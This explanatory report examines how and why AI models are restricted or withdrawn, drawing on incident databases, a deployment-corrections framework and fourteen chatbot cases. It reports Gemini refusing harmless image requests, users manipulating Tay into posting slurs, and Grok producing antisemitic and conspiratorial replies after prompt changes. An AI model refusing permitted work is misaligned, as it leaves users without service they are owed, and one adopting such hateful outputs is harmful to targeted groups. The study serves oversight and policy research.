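# What Gets an AI Model Pulled: Triggers, Thresholds and the Values Behind Them

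## What does it mean to pull a model?

Organizations that release an artificial intelligence (AI) model to the public sometimes take it out of use when something goes wrong, but they do so inconsistently. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI switched off its chatbot Grok's replies in July 2025, within a day of an update after which Grok praised Hitler. New York City kept a chatbot for business owners running for almost two years after reporters showed that owners who followed its advice would break the law. A new mayor ended it to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

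Pulling a model means taking it, or one of its features, out of use after release, wholly or partly, temporarily or permanently. The decision may come from the developer that trained the model, a company or public agency that built a product on it, or a government. What they switch off varies, and it is often something other than the model itself.

### The model and the product around it

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines a model as trained parameters and an architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The parameters, which engineers usually call weights, are numbers that training repeatedly adjusts. The architecture is the fixed plan a computer follows to combine those numbers with a user's question and produce an answer.

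People use a chatbot's weights through other software, which includes at least a box to type into and, in most chatbots, more. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before any user writes to it. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs. Many products also use retrieval, a search step that fetches documents or web pages and adds them to the model's input along with the question.

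One set of weights can serve many products, so a company can close a chatbot while the same model keeps running elsewhere. A fault may be in either the product or the model. xAI's engineers found a fault in the product by experimenting with Grok's instructions until they identified the harmful lines, one of which told it to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. Days later, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, complained in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025) that he had spent hours on the system prompt, trying to steer Grok between what he saw as two political extremes, and that the trouble lay in the underlying model. A new prompt can steer a model, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training.

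### From a filter to a withdrawal

These are the usual responses, from mildest to strongest, for a model that runs on its developer's own servers. The speeds are approximate.

| Response | What it touches | Speed | Side effects | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Product | Minutes to tighten an existing filter, much longer to build a new one | Blocks harmless answers on the same subject | Users who run into a refusal |
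| System prompt change | Product | Minutes to make, hours or days to get right | Can shift answers on unrelated subjects | Few people, unless the developer publishes the prompt |
| Feature pause | One function of the product | Minutes | Harmless uses of the feature stop too | Everyone who uses the feature |
| User or regional restriction | Access | Minutes for an account, longer for a country | Blameless users lose service; determined ones find a way around | Those shut out |
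| Rollback | Model, product or both | Hours, if the earlier version is ready to run | Improvements vanish and old faults return | Mainly business customers whose software relied on the newer version |
| Suspension | Access to the whole model | Minutes to switch off, days or months to restore | Applications built on the model fail | Nearly all users, and soon the press |
| Withdrawal | Access to the whole model | At once in an emergency, months in a planned retirement | Customers must move to another model for good | Nearly all users |

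Filters and prompt changes are patches that alter certain outputs while the model stays in service. Retraining is also a patch, but it is slower and changes the model's weights. The word "pull" begins to apply at the feature pause, because from that step onward someone loses the use of something.

Even the mild measures, such as output filters, involve choices. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that large AI vendors offer, describes several ways to build an output filter: a separate model that classifies each answer, the main model checking itself, or fixed rules. Google's cloud service lets business customers choose among five blocking thresholds for each of four kinds of content, including hate speech and harassment, but gives them no control over its filter for child sexual abuse material. Stricter thresholds also block more harmless text.

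A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. Developers do plan for rollbacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chipmaker NVIDIA's safety framework, which lists returning to a previous version or making the model unavailable as possible responses to serious misuse.

A developer that suspends a model has a stated or possible plan to restore it, while a developer that withdraws one does not. The two can be hard to tell apart at first, and the developer's intentions can change. Many withdrawals have nothing to do with failure. Vendors routinely retire old versions, and *Beyond Training* records that OpenAI notifies customers by email and on a public page. The EU's AI Act uses "withdrawal" differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "withdrawal" means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market,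 while "recall" means taking a system out of service or disabling it once organizations have it. Withdrawing a chatbot, in the ordinary sense, is closer to a recall under the Act.

Strong measures are far more visible to the public than weak ones. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the responses reported in news articles for 9,705 entries in three public incident collections. They warn that engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring mostly stay in companies' internal records. Lawsuits and regulators' orders, by contrast, reach the press. Any tally drawn from news reports will therefore miss many patches and make drastic action look more typical than it is.

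### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

All of these measures work only if the developer, or a partner under contract, controls the machines that run the model. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do with a model after release, such as monitoring its use, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing it, and observes that the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. Anyone who has the copy can run it offline, train the safeguards out of it and pass it on without the developer's help or knowledge.

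The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, states that "sharing model weights is irreversible." Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can delete a download page, which hinders casual users but does not stop a motivated person from finding a copy that somebody else has saved or posted. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Nor can the developer see how people are using the old one. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it has to rely on indirect signs, such as abuse of comparable hosted models or altered versions that appear in public.

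To pull an open-weight model, the developer can only shut down its own hosted version and take down the official download. It can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, just as it can't withdraw a stolen copy of a closed model's weights.

### The deployment corrections framework

The first systematic treatment of these remedies came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) asked what a developer should have ready in case testing fails to catch a dangerous model, or a model becomes dangerous later because users find ways to extend it. They drew on cybersecurity, where companies keep written plans for break-ins. A companion paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), examined the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers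 made in July 2023 and found that they left several matters uncovered, including monitoring and incident response after release.

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible corrections into five categories:

- **User-based restrictions** block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list.
- **Access frequency limits** cap the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of users or of applications.
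- **Capability or feature restrictions** include output filters, a shorter working memory, less autonomy, and an end to customers' own fine-tuning (further training for a special purpose).
- **Use case restrictions** forbid high-stakes applications, narrow the model to particular tasks or cut it off from tools such as web browsing.
- **Shutdown** runs from removal from the market to cutting the power, destroying the model, or barring its return until an independent review approves it.

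A developer can combine these measures. In one hypothetical incident, a company discovers that raising its prompt limit has let people build agents that run a destabilization campaign against a small country. It restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical uses. The list doesn't include rewriting a system prompt, which is understandable in a paper about weapons and sabotage, because instructions offer little protection against someone determined to get around them.

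The work falls into four stages. In preparation, the developer models the threats, sets the triggers for action, decides who has the authority to act, and agrees on fallbacks with its customers, such as an older model or a human operator. During monitoring, it uses repeated tests, automated checks of inputs and outputs, users' reports and the press to separate real incidents from false alarms. In execution, it first warns the authorities, then works on containment and repair. Disabling one account may contain an incident in minutes, but removing the cause may require changes to the model. The developer must then test that the repair has not created new faults. In recovery, it decides whether to restore the model at all, notifies and compensates customers, and reviews why earlier checks missed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues make no firm recommendation on who should have the power to stop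 a model, but they point to Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord.

A company with all of this in place may still hesitate. Pulling a model breaks the applications that customers have built on it. The developer loses income, reputation and some customers for good, and may face legal claims if its contracts don't let it interrupt the service. Rivals that keep similar models running gain business. Open models may soon reach the same level of capability, in which case pulling the model gains only a little time. The decision also gets harder with time. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, before much else depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will be less willing once their models are part of many other products. In some industries, a sudden shutdown could also lead to deaths.

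If a developer sets its alarm thresholds too low, false alarms may lead its staff to stop taking them seriously, or it may pull models unnecessarily. If it sets them too high, it may miss a catastrophe. O'Brien and colleagues propose a graded scale, with a low threshold for mild responses such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown. This is sensible where the effects are reversible, because a mistaken filter is easy to undo. But outsiders seldom see these milder responses, so a developer that filters a subject on slight evidence has little reason to review the decision.

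O'Brien and colleagues wrote the framework only for catastrophic risks, by which they loosely mean harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order, and only for models whose developers control access. They mention toxic chatbots in a footnote. The framework does not cover political speech and is not easily applied to it. Hardly anyone disputes that a recipe for a new pathogen is a harmful output, but with a joke about a politician or a one-sided account of a war, a developer has to decide whether the output is a failure before asking how serious it is. Even for catastrophic risks, the work is unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still finds that existing models of incident response do not fit the risks of the most advanced AI, and calls for standard playbooks.

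### Triggers, thresholds and criteria

The structure of a rule does carry over. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, the danger is that a model makes biological weapons easier to design. If there is demonstrable evidence that someone is using the model to design a novel dangerous pathogen, the company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available to a short list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous-generation model until it has a fix.

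The *trigger* is the event or finding that starts the decision, in this example the evidence of pathogen design. The *threshold* is the level of severity, frequency or probability at which the company acts, which here is a single proven case. A threshold can also be a rate. In another of the imagined incidents, an automatic limit cuts off all but essential users once more than 3% of responses are unsatisfactory. A *criterion* is a rule that sets the response when a given kind of trigger reaches a threshold. A developer can act without a criterion, for example in response to bad press, but then nobody outside the company can tell how it will treat the next case.

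Only some triggers are close to plain fact. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a person's death, which a doctor can certify. It also includes a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, and lawyers and voters may well disagree about whether an output has infringed a right.

An *asymmetric response* is different treatment of failures that are alike in severity, frequency and reach. The Grok and New York chatbot cases do not qualify, because Grok's posts appeared in public on a large social network, while the city's chatbot answered one person at a time and the harm depended on what that person might do next. Showing asymmetry would require two failures that match in severity, frequency and reach but differ in a way that should not matter, such as which party the output insults. Finding such pairs and judging them fairly requires knowing what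 triggers action in practice, what values those triggers reflect, and how developers could make them explicit enough for outsiders to check.

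## How often does a failure end in withdrawal?

A failure that reaches the news seldom ends with the withdrawal of the product. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 publicly reported incidents and found 47, about 4%, in which an AI product or feature was discontinued. The company or user responsible made a public statement in 541 incidents, or 51%. In a larger count with looser definitions, 20% to 25% of cases involved some kind of restriction. All these figures come from press reports, which cover some kinds of failure and response more than others.

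### The incident repositories

AI has no equivalent of the detailed accounts that official investigators publish after air crashes, so researchers work with collections of news stories. Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) on the aviation model, with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. The database accepts any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. Volunteers maintain the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. The AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, is much larger than either. It supplied 7,027 of the 9,705 entries that Popchanovska and colleagues collected, compared with 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AIID.

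A failure gets into such a collection only if a journalist finds it surprising or controversial enough to write about and, in the AIID's case, somebody then submits the article. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most people who submit to the AIID do so once, while a handful, mainly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each. One of these prolific submitters reported searching for further articles on an incident until new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. Almost all the articles are in English.

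The withdrawal rate in these repositories therefore covers only publicized failures, and the rate among all failures is probably lower. Companies under public criticism have more reason to act, and a withdrawal makes an incident more likely to be reported and collected. The repositories can also undercount withdrawals, because articles written in the first days of a scandal don't cover what happens later. New York's business chatbot, for example, stayed online for almost two years after the first critical reports.

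### From public statements to discontinuation

Xiao and colleagues used all 1,060 complete AIAAIC entries from before December 2024. Three researchers read the entries and noted what happened after each incident. They found that 671 incidents had a tangible result, such as a refund, a redesign, a change of staff or an investigation with consequences. The other 389 led only to statements, to an inquiry without consequences, or to no response. The researchers identified ten types of response from a random 200 of the 671, then had GPT-4 Turbo classify all 1,060 incidents by those types. An incident can appear in several rows.

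| Response | Incidents | Share | Most frequent actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and other government bodies (220) |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) |
| Fine, criminal charge, ban or dismissal | 114 | 11% | Regulators and other government bodies (101) |
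| Change of design | 112 | 11% | AI companies (109) |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | General public (70) |
| Change of law or policy | 79 | 7% | Regulators and other government bodies (54) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |

"Discontinuation" here means retiring a product, feature or dataset permanently or for a long time. It covers both Microsoft's closure of its chatbot Tay and the photo app FaceApp's decision to drop a single filter that lightened people's skin to make them look "hot". Removals and recalls are even more varied, and include the deletion of harmful content and Tesla's recall of about 50,000 cars over an aggressive driving mode. Deleting a fake video doesn't affect the model that made it, so most of this row can't simply count as pulling a model. Even if every removal and recall did count,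 and no incident appeared in both rows, the two rows would total 168 incidents, just under 16%.

The count of 47 discontinuations is approximate. To test the automated coding, three people labeled 200 incidents, 20 for each type of response. The model matched their labels for 87% of the actions and 79% of the actors, while the people agreed with one another on 93% and 90%. The 87% is an average over all ten types, and with only 20 test incidents per type, two mistakes more or less would shift the accuracy for discontinuations by ten percentage points. "A few dozen" is therefore a safer description, and the number of discontinuations by AI companies is even less certain. Discontinuations are still much rarer than statements, because no plausible error rate would account for the difference between 47 and 541.

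Companies concede nothing in many of those statements, which include denials and justifications. When Tesla was sued over a crash, for example, it released vehicle logs that suggested the driver was at fault. Design changes, most of which would count as patches, are more than twice as common as discontinuations, even though the press hears of only some of them. Xiao and colleagues note that companies have no duty to explain a discontinuation or stick to it, and that similar functions sometimes come back in modified form.

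### A broader count of restrictions

Popchanovska and colleagues use two labels for actions close to pulling a model. "System & Feature Restrictions" covers taking a service offline, disabling a feature or blocking a class of questions. "Usage & Access Limitations" covers halting deployment in a country, pausing a rollout or confining a system to less risky uses. At least one of these labels appears in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the repository.

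The share of entries that report a restriction depends on which entries are included. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read one article per entry and extracted the reported responses. It returned nothing for 2,803 of the 9,705 entries, either because the article mentioned no response or because it did not describe an AI incident. A formatting error lost nine more, which left 6,893. As a share of all 9,705 entries, restrictions fall to between 14% and 18%. Well-known incidents can also be counted more than once. For example, Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a customer about refunds, has an entry in all three repositories.

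Most of the remaining difference from the 4% in Xiao and colleagues' data comes from definitions, because the two labels include temporary and partial measures, and even promises. One entry got its label because OpenAI announced a patch that would make ChatGPT help users think through personal problems instead of answering them directly, and remind them to take breaks. The article reported only the announcement. Another entry was about a man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, but the restriction in the article applied to another company's product. The labelling also missed some restrictions. The technology site CNET paused its AI-written articles after readers found mistakes in them, but neither of its two entries got a restriction label.

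People found the labels hard to apply as well. Two annotators independently classified the same 300 entries, seeing only the labels' names, not their definitions. One marked a system or feature restriction in 39 entries, the other in 56. The model's labels agreed with each annotator's at least as well as the two annotators' labels agreed with each other. This makes the model a fair substitute for a human reader, but the boundaries of the category remain vague.

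Legal and regulatory measures appear in 33.5% to 44.6% of the classified entries, and explicit denials in only 3% to 4%. Popchanovska and colleagues think the figure for denials is too low, because reporters have little to write about when a company ignores a complaint. Most engineering fixes also go unreported. An entry without a restriction may therefore concern a failure that engineers fixed quickly, or one the company never looked at.

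### Which incidents draw a formal response

In 2023 the AIID's editors began tagging reports in which a developer or deployer (the organization that puts a system to use) officially responds to an incident. Richards and colleagues analyzed the March 2025 version of the database, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. The editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents. The researchers judged that only five of these reports were proactive, official responses from a responsible party. The rest were companies' replies to journalists or regulators, or reactions from victims, parents and politicians.

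Xiao and colleagues counted any public statement, including a denial, so their finding of statements in half of all incidents doesn't necessarily conflict with this. Companies often comment when asked but almost never volunteer an account of what went wrong. Even the five official responses contained little about what the organization had learned or would do differently.

A response seems more likely when it is unclear who is responsible. The same organization had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which both developer and deployer were unknown made up 9% of the database and 29% of the tagged group. Most of these involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), and the reactions came from victims and lawmakers who had no company to turn to. When another business deployed a large technology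 company's language model and something went wrong, the researchers found no response from the developer.

Who is harmed may matter too. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay insulted people on Twitter, but it opened an investigation within a month of a later incident that harmed an organization. Two incidents are very weak evidence, and Richards and colleagues call the pattern tentative. The evidence that legal pressure matters is somewhat stronger. They found seven incidents with tagged responses in which users suffered the harm and one organization was both developer and deployer. In three of them, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data protection law. In the other four, the response was mostly slight, and the strongest was a temporary shutdown of some features.

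Serious harm did not guarantee a response. The researchers found only one response among the cases where governments had used AI systems on the public, some of which led to wrongful arrests. The Detroit police tightened their rules for facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but kept using it.

### What speeds or blocks abandonment

The repositories give frequencies but little information about why some systems are withdrawn and others stay in use. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines that question through 40 campaigns against particular algorithms, 24 of which ended in abandonment. The paper defines abandonment as an organization's decision to stop designing, developing or using a system because of actual or potential harm. This is broader than withdrawing a deployed model because it includes systems that never went into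 service.

The 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, because the researchers chose campaigns that covered a range of fields and were documented well enough to reconstruct a timeline. They found cases by searching incident databases, earlier research and the web, and by asking activists and academics. They stopped adding cases when new ones taught them nothing more. They counted a product with many customers as abandoned if even one customer dropped it. Many of the 40 systems were tools for policing, hiring or allocating public benefits, and few were chatbots.

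The campaigns tended to pass through six phases, though some skipped a phase or returned to an earlier one:

- **Discovery:** the public learns that an algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before residents knew.
- **Diagnosis:** critics test the system's outputs or use public records requests to find out how officials chose and designed it.
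- **Dissemination:** they take their findings to the press, social media or the street.
- **Dialogue:** the owner denies the problem, accepts it or negotiates, often only after the criticism has spread.
- **Decision:** the owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or else a court or lawmaker forces the issue.
- **Death:** the owner winds the system down and deals, or fails to deal, with its past effects. Most owners never revisited the decisions their algorithms had already made. The vendor of the policing tool PredPol changed its name a month after Los Angeles police stopped using it, and kept contracts in other cities.

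By comparing systems that fell within days with those that lasted for years, Johnson and colleagues arrived at seven factors.

| Factor | How it affected abandonment | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Users or subjects | Consumer products fell faster than systems that organizations used on people who might not know of them | Visibility, and who bears the harm |
| Value proposition | An openly stated purpose, such as cutting care budgets, gave critics something to contest | Marketing |
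| Dependencies | Stand-alone products were easier to drop than systems on which other processes relied | Cost of removal |
| Public notice | Early notice let critics stop some systems before launch, while secrecy protected others for months or years | Visibility |
| Access for auditors | Independent tests often led to abandonment, but many systems were closed to outsiders | Access |
| Visible criticism | Viral posts and press coverage brought faster action | Visibility |
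| Regulation | Specific bans took far less time and money than lawsuits under general laws | Legal power |

Severity of harm is not one of the seven factors. The distinction between users and subjects comes closest because it concerns who gets hurt, but it matters mainly because people who use a product know it is there and can complain about it. Four of the factors concern what outsiders can see or test, and a fifth concerns how the owner presents the system to buyers and the public.

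The speed of some decisions is consistent with this. Oregon's human services department had spent four years working on a tool to predict child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a critical story. Two weeks after the story, the department decided to stop. In Idaho, people had to go to court after an algorithm cut their home care. Their lawyers put in 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

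Severity may still make a difference. Every system in the sample had done, or threatened, enough harm to provoke a campaign, so the comparison leaves out minor failures. The researchers compared timelines and did not test the factors statistically. Severe failures also attract more coverage, so it is hard to separate the effects of harm and publicity. The few owners who explained their decisions often named harm as a main reason, although Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders and financial forecasts also played a part. A reasonable reading is that harm starts a campaign and exposure has much to do with how soon it succeeds.

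Most of these factors make it easy to pull a public chatbot over an offensive answer. Users know they are talking to a machine, anyone can test it, and a screenshot is all the evidence a reporter needs. An algorithm that wrongly reduces a disabled person's care hours may do far more damage, but the people affected might not know it exists, and the agency can't switch it off until it has a replacement.

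### Political direction and silent patches

None of the four studies sorts incidents by political direction. Richards and colleagues divided victims into eight groups, including users, employees, prominent people and organizations, but none was based on party or ideology. Xiao and colleagues coded what happened and who did it. These numbers therefore cannot show whether companies act faster when a chatbot insults the left or when it insults the right.

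Adding a political label to the existing entries would not help much. The 47 discontinuations are spread over many kinds of technology, and too few involve political speech to compare after also matching them for severity and reach. Selective news coverage would also distort the comparison. If newspapers gave more space to one side's complaints, the repositories would contain more incidents of that kind, and probably more responses to them, even if every developer treated both sides alike.

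Silent patches could hide a real difference in how a developer treats each group. A developer might quietly filter out insults to one religious group within hours, but leave insults to another in place until a public scandal forced it to suspend the model. The press would report only the suspension, so anyone counting withdrawals would conclude that the developer had been stricter about the second group, even though it had protected the first one sooner.

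## Which offensive or political outputs have taken models offline?

Companies have taken chatbots offline for praising Hitler, for rejecting the Chinese Communist Party and for inventing a sexual assault allegation against a US senator. They have also left a chatbot running after it gave antisemitic replies, and corrected one-sided political answers without interrupting the service. Across fourteen well-known cases from 2016 to 2025, the political direction of an output is a poor guide to how strongly the company responded. Better guides are what the company could switch off and how much would stop working as a result.

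### Fourteen cases compared

In the table, time to action runs from the launch or update that led to the outputs if its date is public, and otherwise from the first widely shared complaint. The reasons listed are the ones the companies gave. Because these are famous cases, they can't show how often a given kind of output leads to a shutdown.

| Case | Output | Who objected or suffered | Time to action | Response | Who decided | Reason given | Return |
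|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Racist and antisemitic posts | Jewish people, racial minorities, women | 16 hours from launch | Withdrawal | Microsoft | Coordinated abuse by users | Only with better defenses; never returned for good |
| BabyQ and XiaoBing, mid-2017 | Unpatriotic answers | Chinese nationalists, probably officials | Unclear | Suspension | Tencent | "Adjustments" | After adjustments |
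| Lee Luda, January 2021 | Hostile remarks about lesbians and others | Minorities; people whose messages trained it | Under 3 weeks from launch | Suspension | Scatter Lab | Hateful remarks, privacy complaints | New version in 2022 |
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Antisemitic conspiracy theories, false election claims | Jewish people | None taken | Stayed in use | Meta | Research needs public testing | Not applicable |
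| Galactica, November 2022 | Invented science | Scientists | 3 days from launch | Withdrawal of the public demo | Meta | Community feedback | No condition stated |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | Nazi soldiers as people of color; refusals to draw white people | Mainly conservatives | 3 weeks from launch | Feature pause | Google | Inaccurate, offensive images | After improvement and testing; partial return in 6 months |
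| Gemini on Modi, February 2024 | Answer linking India's prime minister to fascism | Indian government | A day or two | Patch | Google | Unreliable on current events | Not applicable |
| Grok on ballots, August 2024 | False claim that Democrats had missed ballot deadlines | Democrats, election officials | Weeks | Patch | xAI | Officials' request | Not applicable |
| Alexa, September 2024 | Reasons to vote for Harris, none for Trump | Trump supporters | Hours | Patch | Amazon | Error | Not applicable |
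| Grok on misinformation, February 2025 | Answers that spared Musk and Trump | Their critics | Soon after users noticed | Patch | xAI | An employee's unapproved change | Not applicable |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | "White genocide" in unrelated replies | Users, opponents of the theory | Hours | Patch | xAI | Unauthorized change | Not applicable |
| Grok on Jews, July 2025 | Praise of Hitler, antisemitic stereotypes | Jewish people | 16 hours from update | Suspension of public replies | xAI | Outdated instructions | After repairs, within days |
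| Grok's X account, August 2025 | Possibly its statements on Gaza | Possibly supporters of Israel | Unclear | Suspension for 15 to 20 minutes | X | "A dumb error" | No condition stated |
| Gemma, October 2025 | Invented criminal allegations | Senator Blackburn | 1 day from her letter | Withdrawal from one website | Google | Wrong kind of user | No condition stated |

In eight of these cases, people lost access to a product or feature, sometimes for only minutes. In the other six, the company patched the product or didn't change it.

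### The early chatbots

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American woman and learned from its conversations. Some users taught it slurs, and others used a "repeat after me" function to make it post whatever they liked. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), blaming a coordinated attack by a small group. A week after the launch, Microsoft briefly put Tay back online by accident during testing, then shut it down permanently.

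The following year the Chinese company Tencent removed two chatbots from its messaging app QQ. BabyQ had answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party, and XiaoBing had told users that its "China dream" was to go to America. Tencent said only that the bots needed adjustments. When reporters then raised politics with BabyQ on its developer's website, it changed the subject. In most countries the original answers would pass as jokes rather than failures.

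The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee Luda on January 11, 2021. Luda, which had the persona of a 20-year-old student, had told users that it hated lesbians. Users of another of the start-up's apps were also complaining that Scatter Lab had trained Luda on their private messages, so it isn't clear whether the company would have suspended the chatbot for hate speech alone.

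Meta made opposite choices about two models within about three months. In August 2022 it opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the US. Within days the bot was repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories and telling people that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Meta kept it online. Joelle Pineau, who led the company's AI research, called such replies painful to see but argued that public demonstrations were necessary to build better systems. In November Meta released Galactica, a model for writing scientific text, and scientists showed that it produced convincing nonsense with invented references. Meta took down the demonstration but let researchers keep downloading the model.

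BlenderBot was the more offensive of the two products, but Meta withdrew the scientific tool instead. Perhaps Meta tolerated more offense from BlenderBot because it had introduced the bot as an experiment in conversation, whereas invented references defeated the purpose of a scientific tool. Both products carried warnings, so warnings don't explain the difference.

### Google's pause of images of people

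Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Users soon shared pictures that showed Nazi soldiers and America's Founding Fathers as people of color, along with Gemini's refusals to draw white people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google paused the feature on February 22, after critics including Musk had called the company "woke".

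A day later, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, described two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for open-ended requests, such as one for football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those with a particular historical setting. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan apologized and promised significant improvement and "extensive testing" before the feature came back. AP called this a partial explanation. Raghavan didn't explain, for example, how the faults got through the tests before launch.

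The pause lasted just over six months for the first users to regain the feature and longer for everyone else. Google announced the return on August 28, 2024, the date of Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google said in *New in Gemini* that paying customers would get early access over the following days, starting in English. Imagen 3 replaced Imagen 2. The new version would not support photorealistic images of identifiable people, any images of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. None of these limits concerned the historical errors that had caused the pause. For those, Google cited technical improvements, new test sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures, but it gave no test results or passing threshold.

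Inaccuracy, the reason Google gave, doesn't fully explain why it paused pictures of people. In the same post, Raghavan warned that Gemini's text could also be wrong, especially about current events and "hot-button topics", and recommended Google Search instead, yet Google left the text answers running. It could pause pictures of people without affecting the rest of the chatbot, while pausing text would have meant closing Gemini altogether. The pictures were also wrong in ways anyone could see at a glance.

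The length of the pause is easier to justify. Google had added the tuning to prevent the opposite fault, drawing people of only one ethnicity, so it couldn't simply delete it. Engineers had to find a way to distinguish requests for a varied group from requests for a specific one, which is harder than restoring an old prompt. It is still not obvious why the tool had to stop drawing people altogether in the meantime, when nobody had complained about many of its pictures.

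### Grok and South Africa

Grok answers questions publicly on X, Musk's social network, so a single fault can appear in thousands of conversations. For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes a user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got an answer that never mentioned baseball. There is no evidence that South Africa has organized killings of white farmers.

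xAI did not shut Grok down. The replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, while the company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Its statement, which appears in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", in violation of xAI's policies and values. xAI restored the earlier prompt, promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and announced stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring.

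xAI never named the person responsible. Gizmodo pointed out that on the previous day Musk had shared a post claiming that a field of crosses stood for murdered white farmers, and that Grok had corrected it. The timing is suggestive, but Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof of Musk's involvement.

xAI's objection was mostly procedural: an employee had bypassed review, so the change was wrong whatever its content. It is unclear what xAI would do about a similar instruction that had gone through review. The explanation also fits the timing of one related reply badly. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) dates a reply in which Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll to May 15, after the South Africa replies had stopped. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* records that xAI attributed this reply to the same change. That could be true if the change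 still affected Grok after the South Africa replies stopped, but xAI did not publish enough to settle it.

### Grok praises Hitler

Two months later xAI did suspend Grok's public replies. The events leading to this began in June, when Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes the answer as correct. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. His dislike of the answer was enough to prompt a patch. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

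On July 8 Grok began posting about Jewish surnames, adding the phrase "every damn time", which the far right uses to blame Jews for events. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", Grok recommended Hitler and, in a later reply, described rounding people up into camps. It called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into calling for a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape scenes.

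xAI's own timeline, which Engadget reproduced, starts with an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. Staff noticed the posts the next morning. The company disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, which would be around 3 p.m. on July 8. Since "morning" ends at noon, Grok must have gone on posting for at least three hours after the staff knew. It stopped giving text replies first and continued for a while with images, then stopped those too. In a statement that evening, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI thanked X's users for helping it to identify such problems quickly. Some of the posts were still visible after others had gone, according to heise's *After revision*.

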